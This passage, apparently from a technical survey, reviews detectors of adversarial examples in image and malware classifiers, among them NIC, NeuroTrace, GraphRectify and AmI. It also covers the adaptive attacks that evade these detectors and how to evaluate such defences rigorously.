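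These results probably overstate how hard NIC is to evade, because the attack's two goals conflicted. It tried to give an altered 4 a new label while keeping the hidden layers as they were for the original 4. The shortened network for the last hidden layer is almost a copy of the classifier, so the attack was rewarded for changing the classifier's label and penalised for changing nearly the same output. NIC accepts any image with ordinary activations, even if they differ from those of the original image. An attacker would do better to make the network respond to the altered 4 as it does to a real 9, a strategy that Tramèr and colleagues found effective against many detectors.

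Taking 20 minutes per image is also unlikely to deter an attacker, who may need only one image and can use a faster computer. No one appears to have published a later attack aimed specifically at NIC, so the best evidence is that a poorly chosen attack evaded it 97% of the time by making large changes to the images.

### Critical graphs and whole graphs

NIC examines neighbouring layers in pairs, while later detectors represent the whole computation as a graph of nodes joined by edges.

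CIGA, which Fei Zhang and three colleagues published in 2024, builds a "critical inference graph" for each input. According to Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) in *DeepProv*, CIGA selects the graph's nodes by layer-wise relevance propagation. This method distributes the predicted label's score backwards among the neurons that produced it, much as effective path does with contributions. CIGA then trains one-class classifiers on the graphs of ordinary inputs and, like NIC, needs no adversarial examples.

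Ben Hmida and colleagues object that CIGA discards every neuron that seems irrelevant to the label, although those neurons may also behave differently under attack. Their alternative, the inference provenance graph, keeps every neuron that the input activates. They took the idea from computer security, where investigators use system logs to graph which programs opened which files and trace how an intruder got in.

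In an inference provenance graph, each node is an active neuron, or an active channel in a convolutional layer, and stores its activation. Each edge is the learned weight between two nodes. Suppose an image activates 60 of the 100 neurons in the digit network's first hidden layer and 20 of the 50 in its second. The graph then has 1,200 of the 5,000 edges between those layers. The weights are the same for every image, so two graphs from the same network can differ only in their nodes, edges, and activations.

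A graph neural network can then classify the whole graph. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing its activation. In each round, the node combines its list with those of its neighbours, so after three rounds its list reflects nodes up to three edges away. The network then merges all the nodes' lists and labels the graph. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their graph networks distinguished ordinary from adversarial graphs with 99% accuracy.

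DeepProv uses this mainly to repair a classifier rather than to reject inputs. It identifies the neurons that behave differently under attack, switches off those that are active only for adversarial inputs, and moves the others towards their typical values for ordinary inputs. On MNIST, a repair based on FGSM images raised accuracy under FGSM from 5.9% to 73.1%. A repair based on a different attack, Square, raised it only to 9.0%, so a repair based on one attack does not always help against another. On a ResNet-18, the repairs had less effect until Ben Hmida and colleagues added a detector to decide which inputs to apply them to. The repair then depends on the detector, and they report no attack designed to evade it.

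### NeuroTrace

Ben Hmida and Khan turned these graphs into a dedicated detector, NeuroTrace, in April 2026. Each graph has one node per channel in convolutional layers and one per neuron in fully connected layers. Each node stores the mean and ℓ2 norm of its activations and the fraction that are zero or near zero. Nodes below a fixed strength are marked as inactive. The edges store the network's weights, averaged or otherwise combined where a channel has many. A three-layer graph neural network then estimates the probability that the input is adversarial.

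The image classifier was a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, with about 95% accuracy. Ben Hmida and Khan attacked it in six ways:

- FGSM, PGD and APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, use the classifier's gradients.
- SPSA estimates the gradient by making small random changes and observing the output.
- Square adds random square patches and keeps those that help.
- SIT transforms blocks of the image while computing the attack on another network, so that the result is more likely to transfer.

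They call the last three attacks black-box because the attacker does not see the classifier's parameters. For each attack, they trained a detector on 800 ordinary and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. In a second experiment, they trained one detector on all six attacks. In a third, they trained the detector only on gradient-based attacks and tested it on the black-box ones, or the reverse. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

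| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on all six | Trained on the other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 90.5% | 100% | 96.7% |
| APGD | 89.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Square | 98.0% | 100% | 96.7% |
| SPSA | 97.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| SIT | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |

The AUC was above 0.99 in every case. Ben Hmida and Khan consider the last column their strongest evidence, because there the detector faced a kind of attack it had not been trained on. This result suggests that quite different attacks leave similar traces in the network.

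But the test behind that column seems to have been very small. All its detection rates are multiples of one thirtieth and its accuracies are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 30 adversarial and 30 ordinary images per attack. With 30 ordinary images, a false positive rate of 1% can only mean no false alarms. A detector that wrongly rejected 5% of ordinary images would still have a 21% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size.

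Ben Hmida and Khan also tested two malware classifiers. One uses features of Windows program files, such as the text and functions they contain, without running them. The other uses a record of what a program does when run in a sealed test environment. NeuroTrace separated ordinary from adversarial inputs perfectly for both, but each was tested against only one attack. The results table lists a detection rate of zero at 1% false positives for both classifiers, which Ben Hmida and Khan attribute to an artifact of the calculation when scores separate almost perfectly.

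On CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace caught more adversarial images than CIGA from each of the six attacks. Against PGD and APGD, NeuroTrace's detection rate was 99.75% and CIGA's was 90%. NeuroTrace had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from adversarial examples, while CIGA learns only from ordinary inputs. The NeuroTrace paper includes no comparison with a detector that doesn't use graphs.

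### How much the graphs add

NeuroTrace needs adversarial examples for training, so a defender has to guess what future attacks will look like. This limits what the results show about real attacks. The test on unfamiliar attack types reduces this concern, but all six attacks had the same aim of fooling the classifier and the same maximum perturbation size.

The other problem is the size of the attack budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker change a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to anything from 0.2 to 0.8, while the more common budget of 8/255 only allows 0.47 to 0.53. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full amount, which at 0.3 produces obvious noise. A simple program that measures noise in the image might also catch many of these attacks. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test a smaller budget, so it is unclear how much of the method's success comes from the graph.

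The ResNet-20 graphs averaged 2,330 nodes under each of the three attacks, FGSM, PGD and Square, and the average number of edges differed by less than 0.2%. If the shape of the graph hardly varies, the detector may be relying mostly on activation strengths, which a simpler model could use directly. Ben Hmida and Khan leave an experiment that would separate the contributions of nodes and edges for later work.

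Extracting a graph was slow. They measured 16 to 21 seconds and 5.3 MB per graph for the ResNet-20, 25 seconds and 6.2 MB for the malware classifier that reads files, and 4 seconds and 1 MB for the one that observes behaviour. At 16 seconds each, a million images would take 185 days on one machine, and their graphs would fill 5.3 TB. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 15 to 25 milliseconds and 0.5 to 2 MB for the ResNet-20, and they do not explain the difference. They recommend the current version for offline investigations and not for systems that need a quick answer.

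Ben Hmida and Khan say they have not tested NeuroTrace against an attack designed to fool both it and the classifier, and they call that test a crucial next step. Such an attack looks feasible because the detector is itself a neural network and most of its inputs change smoothly with the image. The same was true of Dense Layer Analysis, which an adaptive attack defeated completely.

### GraphRectify: moving a detector to a new network

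A detector that reads hidden layers stops working when the defender replaces the classifier, because the new network's activations mean something different. In *GraphRectify* (October 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far try to reuse the old detector instead of training another from scratch.

Their graph is much smaller than NeuroTrace's. It has one node for each of four stages in the network, and each node is a list of 128 numbers that summarises its stage. For each image, the method sets the edge weights by taking the cosine similarity between each pair of nodes, replacing negative values with zero, adding 1 to each node's link to itself and scaling each node's weights to sum to 1. In a graph of only two nodes with a similarity of 0.5, each node's link to itself would have a weight of 0.8 and its link to the other node a weight of 0.2. A graph neural network learns from these graphs to tell ordinary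 images from PGD examples.

To move the detector, the defender keeps this graph network fixed and learns new summaries for the new classifier's stages. A small extra network, the rectifier, then corrects each new node v_new using the old classifier's node v_old for the same image:

v′ = v_new + 0.1·tanh(R(v_new, v_old)).

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the correction can change each number by at most 0.1. The defender has to keep running the old classifier alongside the new one, which takes more computation.

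Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested only attacks that target the detector as well as the classifier. Each attack solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − B(r(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

L is the classifier's loss for the true label y. B is the detector's loss with "ordinary" as the correct answer, so it is small when the detector accepts the image. The two terms have equal weight. The tests covered three pairs of old and new networks and the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. STL-10 is a set of photographs with fewer labelled examples.

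Averaged over all the tests, these attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%. GraphRectify had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. An old detector used without adaptation had an AUC of 0.30, which is worse than chance. GraphRectify's advantage was largest, at 0.85 against 0.78, when the new network was of a different type. However, training from scratch did better when only 1% of the new training data was available.

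The paper gives no results for attacks that ignore the detector, so it does not show how much detection fell when the attacker took it into account. An AUC of 0.88 under adaptive attack is still high for this literature, but the detector's accuracy at the fixed threshold was only 71%.

The attack may also have been too weak. When the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.01, the image is already misclassified, but lowering that probability to 0.001 still raises L by 2.3. Lowering the detector's probability of an attack from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces B by 2.2, so the attack gains slightly more from making a wrong label more certain than from evading the detector. An attacker could stop raising L once the label is wrong, or give the detector more weight, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the weights equal in every test.

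Their results by attack are consistent with this concern. The detector's AUC was 0.84 against FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.91 against the APGD-style attack, which takes 100. More steps should help an attacker evade the detector, which would lower the AUC. Some of FGSM's images may have looked ordinary because they failed to fool the classifier, but the longer attacks may also have used most of their extra steps on the classifier's loss.

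### Signatures that guide training

*Learning to Verify*, published the following month by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, uses hidden activations only during training. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier rejects an image when it gives a low probability to the classifier's label. During training, the hidden activations serve as "signatures" that help to make harder adversarial examples.

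To build the signature of a class, the defender collects activations from the classifier's last eight sizeable layers, both for real images of that class and for adversarial images that the classifier wrongly puts in it. The defender then uses mutual information, a statistical measure, to pick up to 256 neurons that best separate the two groups. For each neuron, the signature records the median activation for real images and how much the activation usually varies. If a neuron has a median of 2 for real 9s and usually varies by 0.5, an activation of 3.5 differs from the median by three times the usual variation.

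In training, the defender looks for an altered image u that solves

minimise L(f(u), t) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05·G(u, t), within an ℓ∞ change of 8/255.

Here f is the classifier, g the verifier, y the true label and t the wrong label. The first term pushes the classifier's output towards t, the second pushes the verifier's output away from y, and G penalises activations that do not fit the signature of t. For example, a 4 is altered so that the classifier labels it 9, the verifier fails to recognise it as a 4, and its activations in the classifier's late layers resemble those of a 9. The verifier is then trained to label this image 4. The defender discards the signatures after training.

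When PGD targeted both networks, the verifier still accepted more than half of the successful attacks on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it accepted about 95% of successful CW attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3, a kind of perturbation its training did not include.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained verifiers without signatures, leaving everything else the same. The table shows the results under adaptive attack:

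| Dataset and attack | AUC with signatures | AUC without | Attacks accepted with signatures | Attacks accepted without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 57% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, CW | 0.65 | 0.66 | 96% | 95% |
| SVHN, PGD | 0.81 | 0.86 | 56% | 53% |
| SVHN, CW | 0.71 | 0.74 | 95% | 95% |

The signatures made the verifier more accurate on ordinary images but worse at detecting attacks, possibly because training attacks that must also imitate a signature have less freedom to confuse the verifier and are therefore easier examples. Removing the adversarial training had a far larger effect. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUC under PGD from 0.82 to 0.01, and the verifier accepted 99.8% of the attacks.

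For comparison, they attacked a logistic regression detector that reads the classifier's hidden activations at run time. It accepted at least 98% of the successful adversarial images on each of the three datasets. The verifier did much better, but its protection comes from adversarial training, and once trained, it does not use the classifier's hidden layers.

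## AmI: strengthening interpretable neurons and comparing the labels

NIC, NeuroTrace and the path checks learn what a network's usual activations look like without asking what any neuron responds to. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, start instead from features that a person can name. Their method, AmI, works on face recognition. It finds neurons that respond to the eyes, nose or mouth, makes a second copy of the network in which those neurons count for more, and rejects any photograph that the two copies label differently. (Shiqing Ma, the second author, also led the work on NIC.)

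Their main example is a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher, altered so that the network identifies her as the actor A.J. Buckley. Her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged, so Tao and colleagues reason that the wrong label cannot depend on them and must come from neurons that respond to something people don't perceive. Turning those neurons down and the facial-feature neurons up should therefore change the label. An unaltered photograph should keep its label, because its facial features already supported that label.

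### Finding the witness neurons

Tao and colleagues call a neuron that corresponds to a facial feature a witness, and they test the link in both directions. For the nose, the procedure is:

1. Paste other people's noses onto a photograph. In each layer, keep the neurons whose activations change by more than the layer's median change.
2. Paste the original nose onto other people's faces. Keep the neurons whose activations differ from those for the original photograph by no more than the median.
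3. Take the neurons that passed both steps as the witnesses for the nose.

A neuron that passes only the first step may react to any change in the face, while one that passes only the second may not respond to noses at all. Ten photographs are enough for both steps, with a program outlining the facial features and a person labeling them.

Tao and colleagues swap noses instead of blanking them out because blanking would find neurons that register whether a nose is present, which doesn't help identify the person.

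Each step keeps about half of a layer, and two unrelated halves of a 512-neuron layer would share about 128 neurons. But AmI found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer, counting each channel of a convolutional layer as one neuron. Most neurons that react strongly to a new nose apparently also react when the nose stays the same and the rest of the face changes.

To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict from these neurons' activations whether a feature such as a nose was present. It was right 93.5–99% of the time on photographs from the dataset used to find the witnesses, and 84.5–97.5% on another dataset. But they had just rejected the presence of a nose as a basis for identifying people, and this test does not show that the neurons' activations distinguish Fisher's nose from Buckley's.

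### The scaling rules

The second network has the same weights as the first and needs no training. As it processes a photograph, it rescales the activations in each layer. A witness with activation v changes to

v′ = ε·v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(β·σ)))·v,

where ε (here a scaling factor, not a perturbation budget) is 1.15 and β is 60. A neuron that is not a witness changes only if its activation exceeds μ, the mean for the layer's witnesses:

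v′ = e^(−(v − μ)/(α·σ))·v, with α = 100.

In both rules, σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations, and min is evidently the smallest of those activations. Tao and colleagues chose ε and β using 100 ordinary photographs, so the defender needs no adversarial examples.

These settings make fairly small changes. A witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20%, while a non-witness neuron three standard deviations above the mean shrinks by 3%. The effects can build up over many layers.

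AmI distorts the non-witness neurons in a second way. In one pooling layer, each channel is a 28 × 28 grid of activations. AmI cuts two rows or columns from every edge and stretches the remaining 24 × 24 grid back to 28 × 28. Because witnesses are so rare, this affects nearly the whole layer.

### When the two networks agree

In an invented single-layer example, each label's score is the sum of a contribution from the witnesses and one from all the other neurons. The second network multiplies the witnesses' contribution by 1.2 and the other neurons' contribution by 0.97.

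| Photograph of Fisher | Fisher: witnesses + others | Buckley: witnesses + others | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 + 5 | 2 + 3 | Fisher, 10 to 5 | Fisher, 10.9 to 5.3 |
| Altered, small margin | 5 + 3 | 2 + 6.5 | Buckley, 8.5 to 8 | Fisher, 8.9 to 8.7 |
| Altered, large margin | 5 + 1 | 2 + 12 | Buckley, 14 to 6 | Buckley, 14.0 to 7.0 |
| Altered, witnesses changed | 3 + 4 | 5 + 4 | Buckley, 9 to 7 | Buckley, 9.9 to 7.5 |

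AmI rejects only the second photograph. In the third, the witnesses still put Fisher ahead, but the other neurons put Buckley so far ahead that the rescaling doesn't change the label. If the witnesses put Fisher ahead by 3 points, an attacker must make the other neurons put Buckley ahead by more than 3 to fool the first network, and by more than about 3.7 to fool both. AmI detects the attack only if Buckley's lead from the other neurons is between those two values.

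In the last photograph, Fisher's nose looks the same to a person, but the original reasoning doesn't show that the nose neurons respond to it in the same way. Tao and colleagues chose these neurons by how they reacted to real noses, so we can't infer how they react to small adversarial changes. If an attack makes them respond as they would to Buckley's nose, strengthening them helps the attacker.

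Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that attackers can control a network's apparent reasons as well as its label. They attacked classifiers paired with interpreters, programs that produce a map of which parts of an image mattered most. Their attack uses the usual loss plus the difference between the interpreter's map and a map the attacker chooses. Against an interpreter called Grad-CAM, ordinary PGD and the new attack both produced the chosen wrong label every time. The average distance between the altered image's map and the original's was 0.22 with PGD and 0.07 with the new attack.

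They blame a gap between the classifier and the interpreter, because a map explains only part of what the classifier does and an attacker can exploit the rest. They did not attack AmI, but its witness neurons are also only a small part of the network.

### The original results

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network. They made 100 adversarial photographs with each attack. Two of the attacks add a visible object, either a patch or a pair of printed glasses. On average, AmI detected 94% of the adversarial photographs and rejected 9.91% of ordinary ones, while the earlier feature-squeezing detector detected 55% and rejected 23.3%. AmI rejected 8.97% of 1,000 photographs from a separate dataset, CelebA.

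They also tested parts of the method separately. The table uses the versions of the patch, glasses and CW attacks that target the first label in the network's list.

| Detector | Ordinary rejected | Patch | Glasses | CW (ℓ2) | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 9.9% | 97% | 85% | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| Witnesses from step 1 only | 20.4% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 85% | 76% |
| Witnesses from step 2 only | 30.6% | 89% | 69% | 99% | 87% | 89% |
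| Strengthening only | 2.3% | 8% | 16% | 97% | 46% | 41% |
| Weakening only | 7.9% | 94% | 71% | 99% | 86% | 87% |

Testing the link in both directions clearly reduced false alarms. The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the idea behind AmI, because strengthening the facial-feature neurons did little to detect patches and glasses. Most of the detection came from weakening the other neurons.

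In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), a reviewer asked why strengthening and weakening had different effects. If only the balance between witnesses and other neurons matters, strengthening the witnesses should have much the same effect as weakening the others. The cropping and stretching, which Tao and colleagues count as weakening but did not test alone, may explain part of the difference. AmI may therefore work partly as feature squeezing does, by disturbing the computation enough to change a label that an attack only narrowly produced. Strengthening may have failed against the glasses for another reason, since they cover the eyes and so change what the eye witnesses respond to.

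In another experiment, they left out the witnesses for one feature at a time. Detection fell by less than five points in most cases, and they concluded that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses. But the choice matters a great deal for ordinary photographs. The false positive rate rose from 9.9% to between 18% and 27%, with the largest increase when they left out the nose.

### Carlini's test

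None of the three reviewers asked how AmI would perform against an attacker who knew about it. *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) answers "No" in its one-word abstract and finds that AmI is not robust to such an attacker.

His attack has three steps:

1. Pick a wrong label at random.
2. Using only the original network, alter the photograph until the network gives it that label with high confidence.
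3. Check whether the second network gives the same label. If not, start again with another random label.

The attack always succeeded eventually, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, below its false positive rate of 9.9%. The attack took a median of 25 attempts. Carlini does not say how many photographs he used.

His test differed from the original in several ways, including the confidence of the attacks. Tao and colleagues ran CW with Carlini and Wagner's own code and do not mention a margin. Carlini and Wagner set the margin κ to 0 in their own attacks, a setting that would produce photographs like the second one in the invented example. High-confidence attacks produce photographs more like the third. BIM also usually pushes images further past the boundary, and AmI caught 90% of the BIM images. But Tao and colleagues give no budget for BIM, so it is hard to tell how far past the boundary those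 images were.

Carlini's attack also had no fixed target, so any wrong label counted as a success. Tao and colleagues aimed each targeted attack at a label set in advance, either the first in the list or the one after the correct label. Carlini's result therefore covers an attacker who wants to avoid recognition. He did not test the harder task of being recognized as a particular person, for example to unlock that person's phone.

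Carlini's attack succeeded with small perturbations. The original paper gives no limit on their size, but Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had meant a maximum ℓ∞ change of 0.01, or about 2.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. His attack stayed within that limit, and he notes that almost all earlier work allowed three times as much.

The retries matter most for interpreting the 0%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 2.7% each time. AmI would then have rejected about 97% of individual attempts, close to the 94% that Tao and colleagues reported. The two results are compatible because the 94% counts single attempts, while the 0% counts photographs for which the attacker eventually succeeds.

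Carlini calls the attack oblivious, and the optimisation does ignore AmI. But the attacker uses AmI's decision to choose which image to submit, so the attack is not strictly oblivious. An attacker with a copy of both networks can make these checks in private and submit only an image that works, so AmI offers no protection in that case. An attacker who has to try each image on a live system would usually face a couple of dozen rejections first, which might slow them down, and the operator could lock them out.

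### Changing the settings

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) revisited both sets of results. It found that AmI depends heavily on its hyperparameters, the constants the defender chooses, and that AmI could still detect Carlini's attack with different values. Qian Ma posted the paper in October 2023 and withdrew it nine days later, so it is weak support for AmI.

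The finding is still plausible. If a defender lowers β from 60 to 5, the activation of a witness neuron three standard deviations above the minimum grows by 60% instead of 20%. In the invented example, fooling both networks then takes a lead of almost 5 from the other neurons, up from 3.7, so an altered photograph with a lead of 4.5 is now rejected where it used to pass.

An ordinary photograph with the same scores is rejected too. The network may have recognised Buckley correctly from the shape of his head when his eyes and nose are in shadow, and the stronger rescaling would change that label as well. Judging any new setting therefore requires its false positive rate, which the 2023 abstract does not report. At the original setting, AmI already rejected about one in ten ordinary photographs.

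The abstract also reports no attack designed against the new setting. Catching images selected to pass the old setting is an easy test, because the attacker had no chance to adapt to the new one. An attacker could rerun Carlini's procedure with the new second network, although it might need more attempts.

An adaptive attacker would not need to rely on luck. Write f for the original network, f_s for the strengthened one and t for the wrong label. The attacker could solve

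minimise L(f(x′), t) + L(f_s(x′), t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.01.

The scaling rules and the stretching are smooth almost everywhere, so the gradient passes through both networks and the attacker needs no surrogate loss. Carlini expected an attack aimed at the defence to be much more efficient than his own. He did not run one, partly because he had already made his point with the weaker attack and partly because AmI's code used Caffe, a software framework he did not want to work with.

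## How to test a claim that a check resists attack

In 2017, hardly any new defences against adversarial examples came with an adaptive evaluation. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defences, chosen from three leading machine-learning conferences, and brought each one's accuracy or detection rate well below the published figure. They sent their results to the designers of all thirteen, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed them.

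None of the attacks needed a new technique. The defences' designers had often reused an attack written for an earlier defence, or had optimised a loss that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. The thirteen case studies and later work on detectors suggest a six-step test in which each step catches a different mistake.

In 2020 no automated tool could replace attacks written by hand. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that handwritten attacks broke completely. It also does not work directly on detectors.

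### Fixing the threshold and the budget

The evaluator first sets the detector's threshold on ordinary images that weren't used to build the detector. This catches the error that gave one of Borji's Mahalanobis detectors a false positive rate of 77%. The evaluator then keeps the same threshold for every attack, because changing it for each one would test several different detectors, and a defender can only run one.

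A detector with random components also needs to be tested on repeated submissions of the same unaltered image. When Tramèr and colleagues did this with a classifier that combines three networks with random sampling, it mislabelled the images 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by resubmitting an image until the classifier mislabelled it by chance.

Next, the evaluator states what the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. Readers can then spot tests that are labelled "white-box" even though the attacker didn't account for the detector, and budgets that make no sense. Raghuram and colleagues reported that their neighbour-counting detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST, at a false positive rate of 20%, with ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, points out that 8.9 is much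 more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. The attacker could usually have swapped the digit for a real one with a different label, so the detector's success mainly shows that the attack was weak.

### Attacking each part alone

The third step is to attack the classifier and the detector separately. The attack should fool an ordinary classifier almost every time. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack, and all the later results will make the defence look stronger than it is.

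Tramèr and colleagues found a problem of this kind in a 2019 detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues. The designers' PGD attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and more than 32% of the time with another, although the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. Their PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, so its steps were close to zero whenever the classifier was confident. A stronger attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, and the detector caught none of the attack images.

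Attacking the parts of a defence separately also shows which part makes it robust. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Tramèr and colleagues removed this preprocessing, attacked the network alone, and could not get its accuracy below 10%. Their best attack on the full defence had reduced accuracy to 15%. Most of ME-Net's modest robustness therefore came from training on damaged images, and the preprocessing added little when the network was in use.

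### Masked gradients and surrogate losses

A defence masks its gradients when an attacker can no longer use them to find changes that would work, even though such changes exist. A neighbour vote has this effect because it stays constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero. An attacker can still estimate which changes would shift the vote by comparing its values at points farther apart.

One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, did this deliberately. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps the largest tenth of its activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations a layer keeps, and the output then jumps. Changes of less than 0.1% could make the loss jump, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck.

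The designers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255 for a ResNet-18 that combined the method with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. A ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding the method made the network less robust.

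The designers had also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest attack that doesn't use the target's gradients. Such attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

The fourth step is therefore to build a surrogate for every operation without a useful gradient. Attacks on deep k-nearest neighbours, for example, replaced the neighbour count with a sigmoid. A common shortcut runs the real operation when computing the output and uses the surrogate only when computing the gradient. If the operation returns almost the same image it received, the surrogate can return its input unchanged.

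An evaluator should also test the surrogate. ME-Net's designers assumed that their reconstruction returned something close to the original image, but Tramèr and colleagues found that one of ME-Net's reconstruction methods returned roughly the masked image, with the pixels still missing. The evaluator should check that the real score falls when the surrogate score falls, and should also run an attack that uses no gradients. If that attack does better, the surrogate has made the gradient-based attack miss a weakness.

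### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

The fifth step combines the two goals. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's 2019 detector, *The Odds are Odd*, shows how combining them can go wrong. The detector uses the logits instead of the hidden layers, and is based on the assumption that random noise disturbs an adversarial image more than an ordinary one. For each rival class, it measures the predicted class's lead on the original image, then the average lead over many noisy copies. It rejects the image if the lead drops too much.

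In this invented example, the detector rejects any image whose lead drops by more than 2:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Altered with PGD | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Altered with CW, zero margin | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Altered to copy an ordinary image's logits | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

PGD gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead, and CW produces an image so close to the decision boundary that adding noise returns it to the original class. The detector catches both, but only because neither attack was designed to avoid these signs.

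The designers reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255. The attack they tested averaged over the noise but still raised the classifier's confidence as far as it could, which kept the predicted class's lead over the others abnormal. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each input so that its logits matched those of a real image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught only 10%, because running more tests at the same false positive rate requires a looser threshold for each. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the matching over the noise, the detection rate fell to zero.

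A joint loss can also fail if improving it doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed. Another of the thirteen defences has one detector per class and accepts an image if the predicted class's detector gives it a high enough score. Its designers' attack first made the classifier mislabel the image, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the truck detector has the highest score, the attack keeps raising the truck score, which doesn't help the image get accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time and kept the best result, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% at a false positive rate of 5%.

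### Raising the budget until the attack always succeeds

In the last step, the evaluator raises the limit on how much an attack may change the image until every attack succeeds. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong label and the detector accepts the image. With no limit, an attacker can submit a real image of another class that the detector is known to accept. An attack that still fails at a very high limit is therefore broken, however good the defence is.

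On MNIST, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can label more than about a tenth of them correctly. The reported attacks on the three-network classifier at this budget did not bring its accuracy to zero, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were inadequate. Ptolemy's adaptive test counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier, even when the detector rejected the image.

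### When the two gradients conflict

The usual joint attack adds λ times the suspicion score to the classifier's loss. This works badly when the changes that fool the classifier also raise the suspicion score, because each step towards one goal then undoes some progress towards the other. The right λ can also change during a single attack.

A poorly chosen λ leads to what *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* calls perturbation waste. For example, the attack may push the suspicion score far below the threshold while the label is still correct, using part of its perturbation budget to lower a score that already passed the check.

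Two proposed remedies do without λ. One of them, selective gradient descent, checks the label before each step. It follows only the classifier's gradient when the image does not have the chosen wrong label, and only the detector's gradient when it does.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent takes turns in the same way, but first removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. Let a be the direction that most quickly brings the classifier to the wrong label, and b the direction that most quickly lowers the suspicion score. The steps are

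a − (a·b / b·b) b, while the label is not yet the chosen one,

b − (a·b / a·a) a, once it is.

Take an image with two pixels, where a = (4, 0) and b = (−1, 1). Brightening the first pixel helps to fool the classifier, but the detector becomes less suspicious if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. Progress towards each goal is the step multiplied by that goal's direction, so a negative number means the step makes things worse:

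| Step | Direction | Progress with the classifier | Progress with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | (4, 0) | 16 | −4 |
| Detector only | (−1, 1) | −4 | 2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (3, 1) | 12 | −2 |
| Orthogonal, classifier's turn | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| Orthogonal, detector's turn | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum makes progress on both goals only if λ is between 2 and 4, and an attacker wouldn't know that range in advance. The orthogonal steps don't require choosing λ, but they are slower and preserve progress on the other goal only approximately, because the gradients change as the image changes. If a and b pointed in exactly opposite directions, nothing would remain after the subtraction and the attack would stall.

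### The result against dense-layer analysis

Bryniarski and colleagues used both methods against Dense Layer Analysis, the detector introduced in *DLA* (Sperl, Kao and colleagues, 2019). It joins the activations of a classifier's fully connected layers into one list and passes it to a six-layer "alarm" network. Sperl, Kao and colleagues tested the detector on oblivious attacks. On MNIST, it had an average false positive rate of 2% and missed an average of 1% of attacks. On CIFAR-10, those averages were 22% and 16%.

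Sperl and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, using CW with a combined loss. It succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 84.1% on CIFAR-10. They still reported a large gain in security, because the mean ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.14 without the detector to 5.06 with it.

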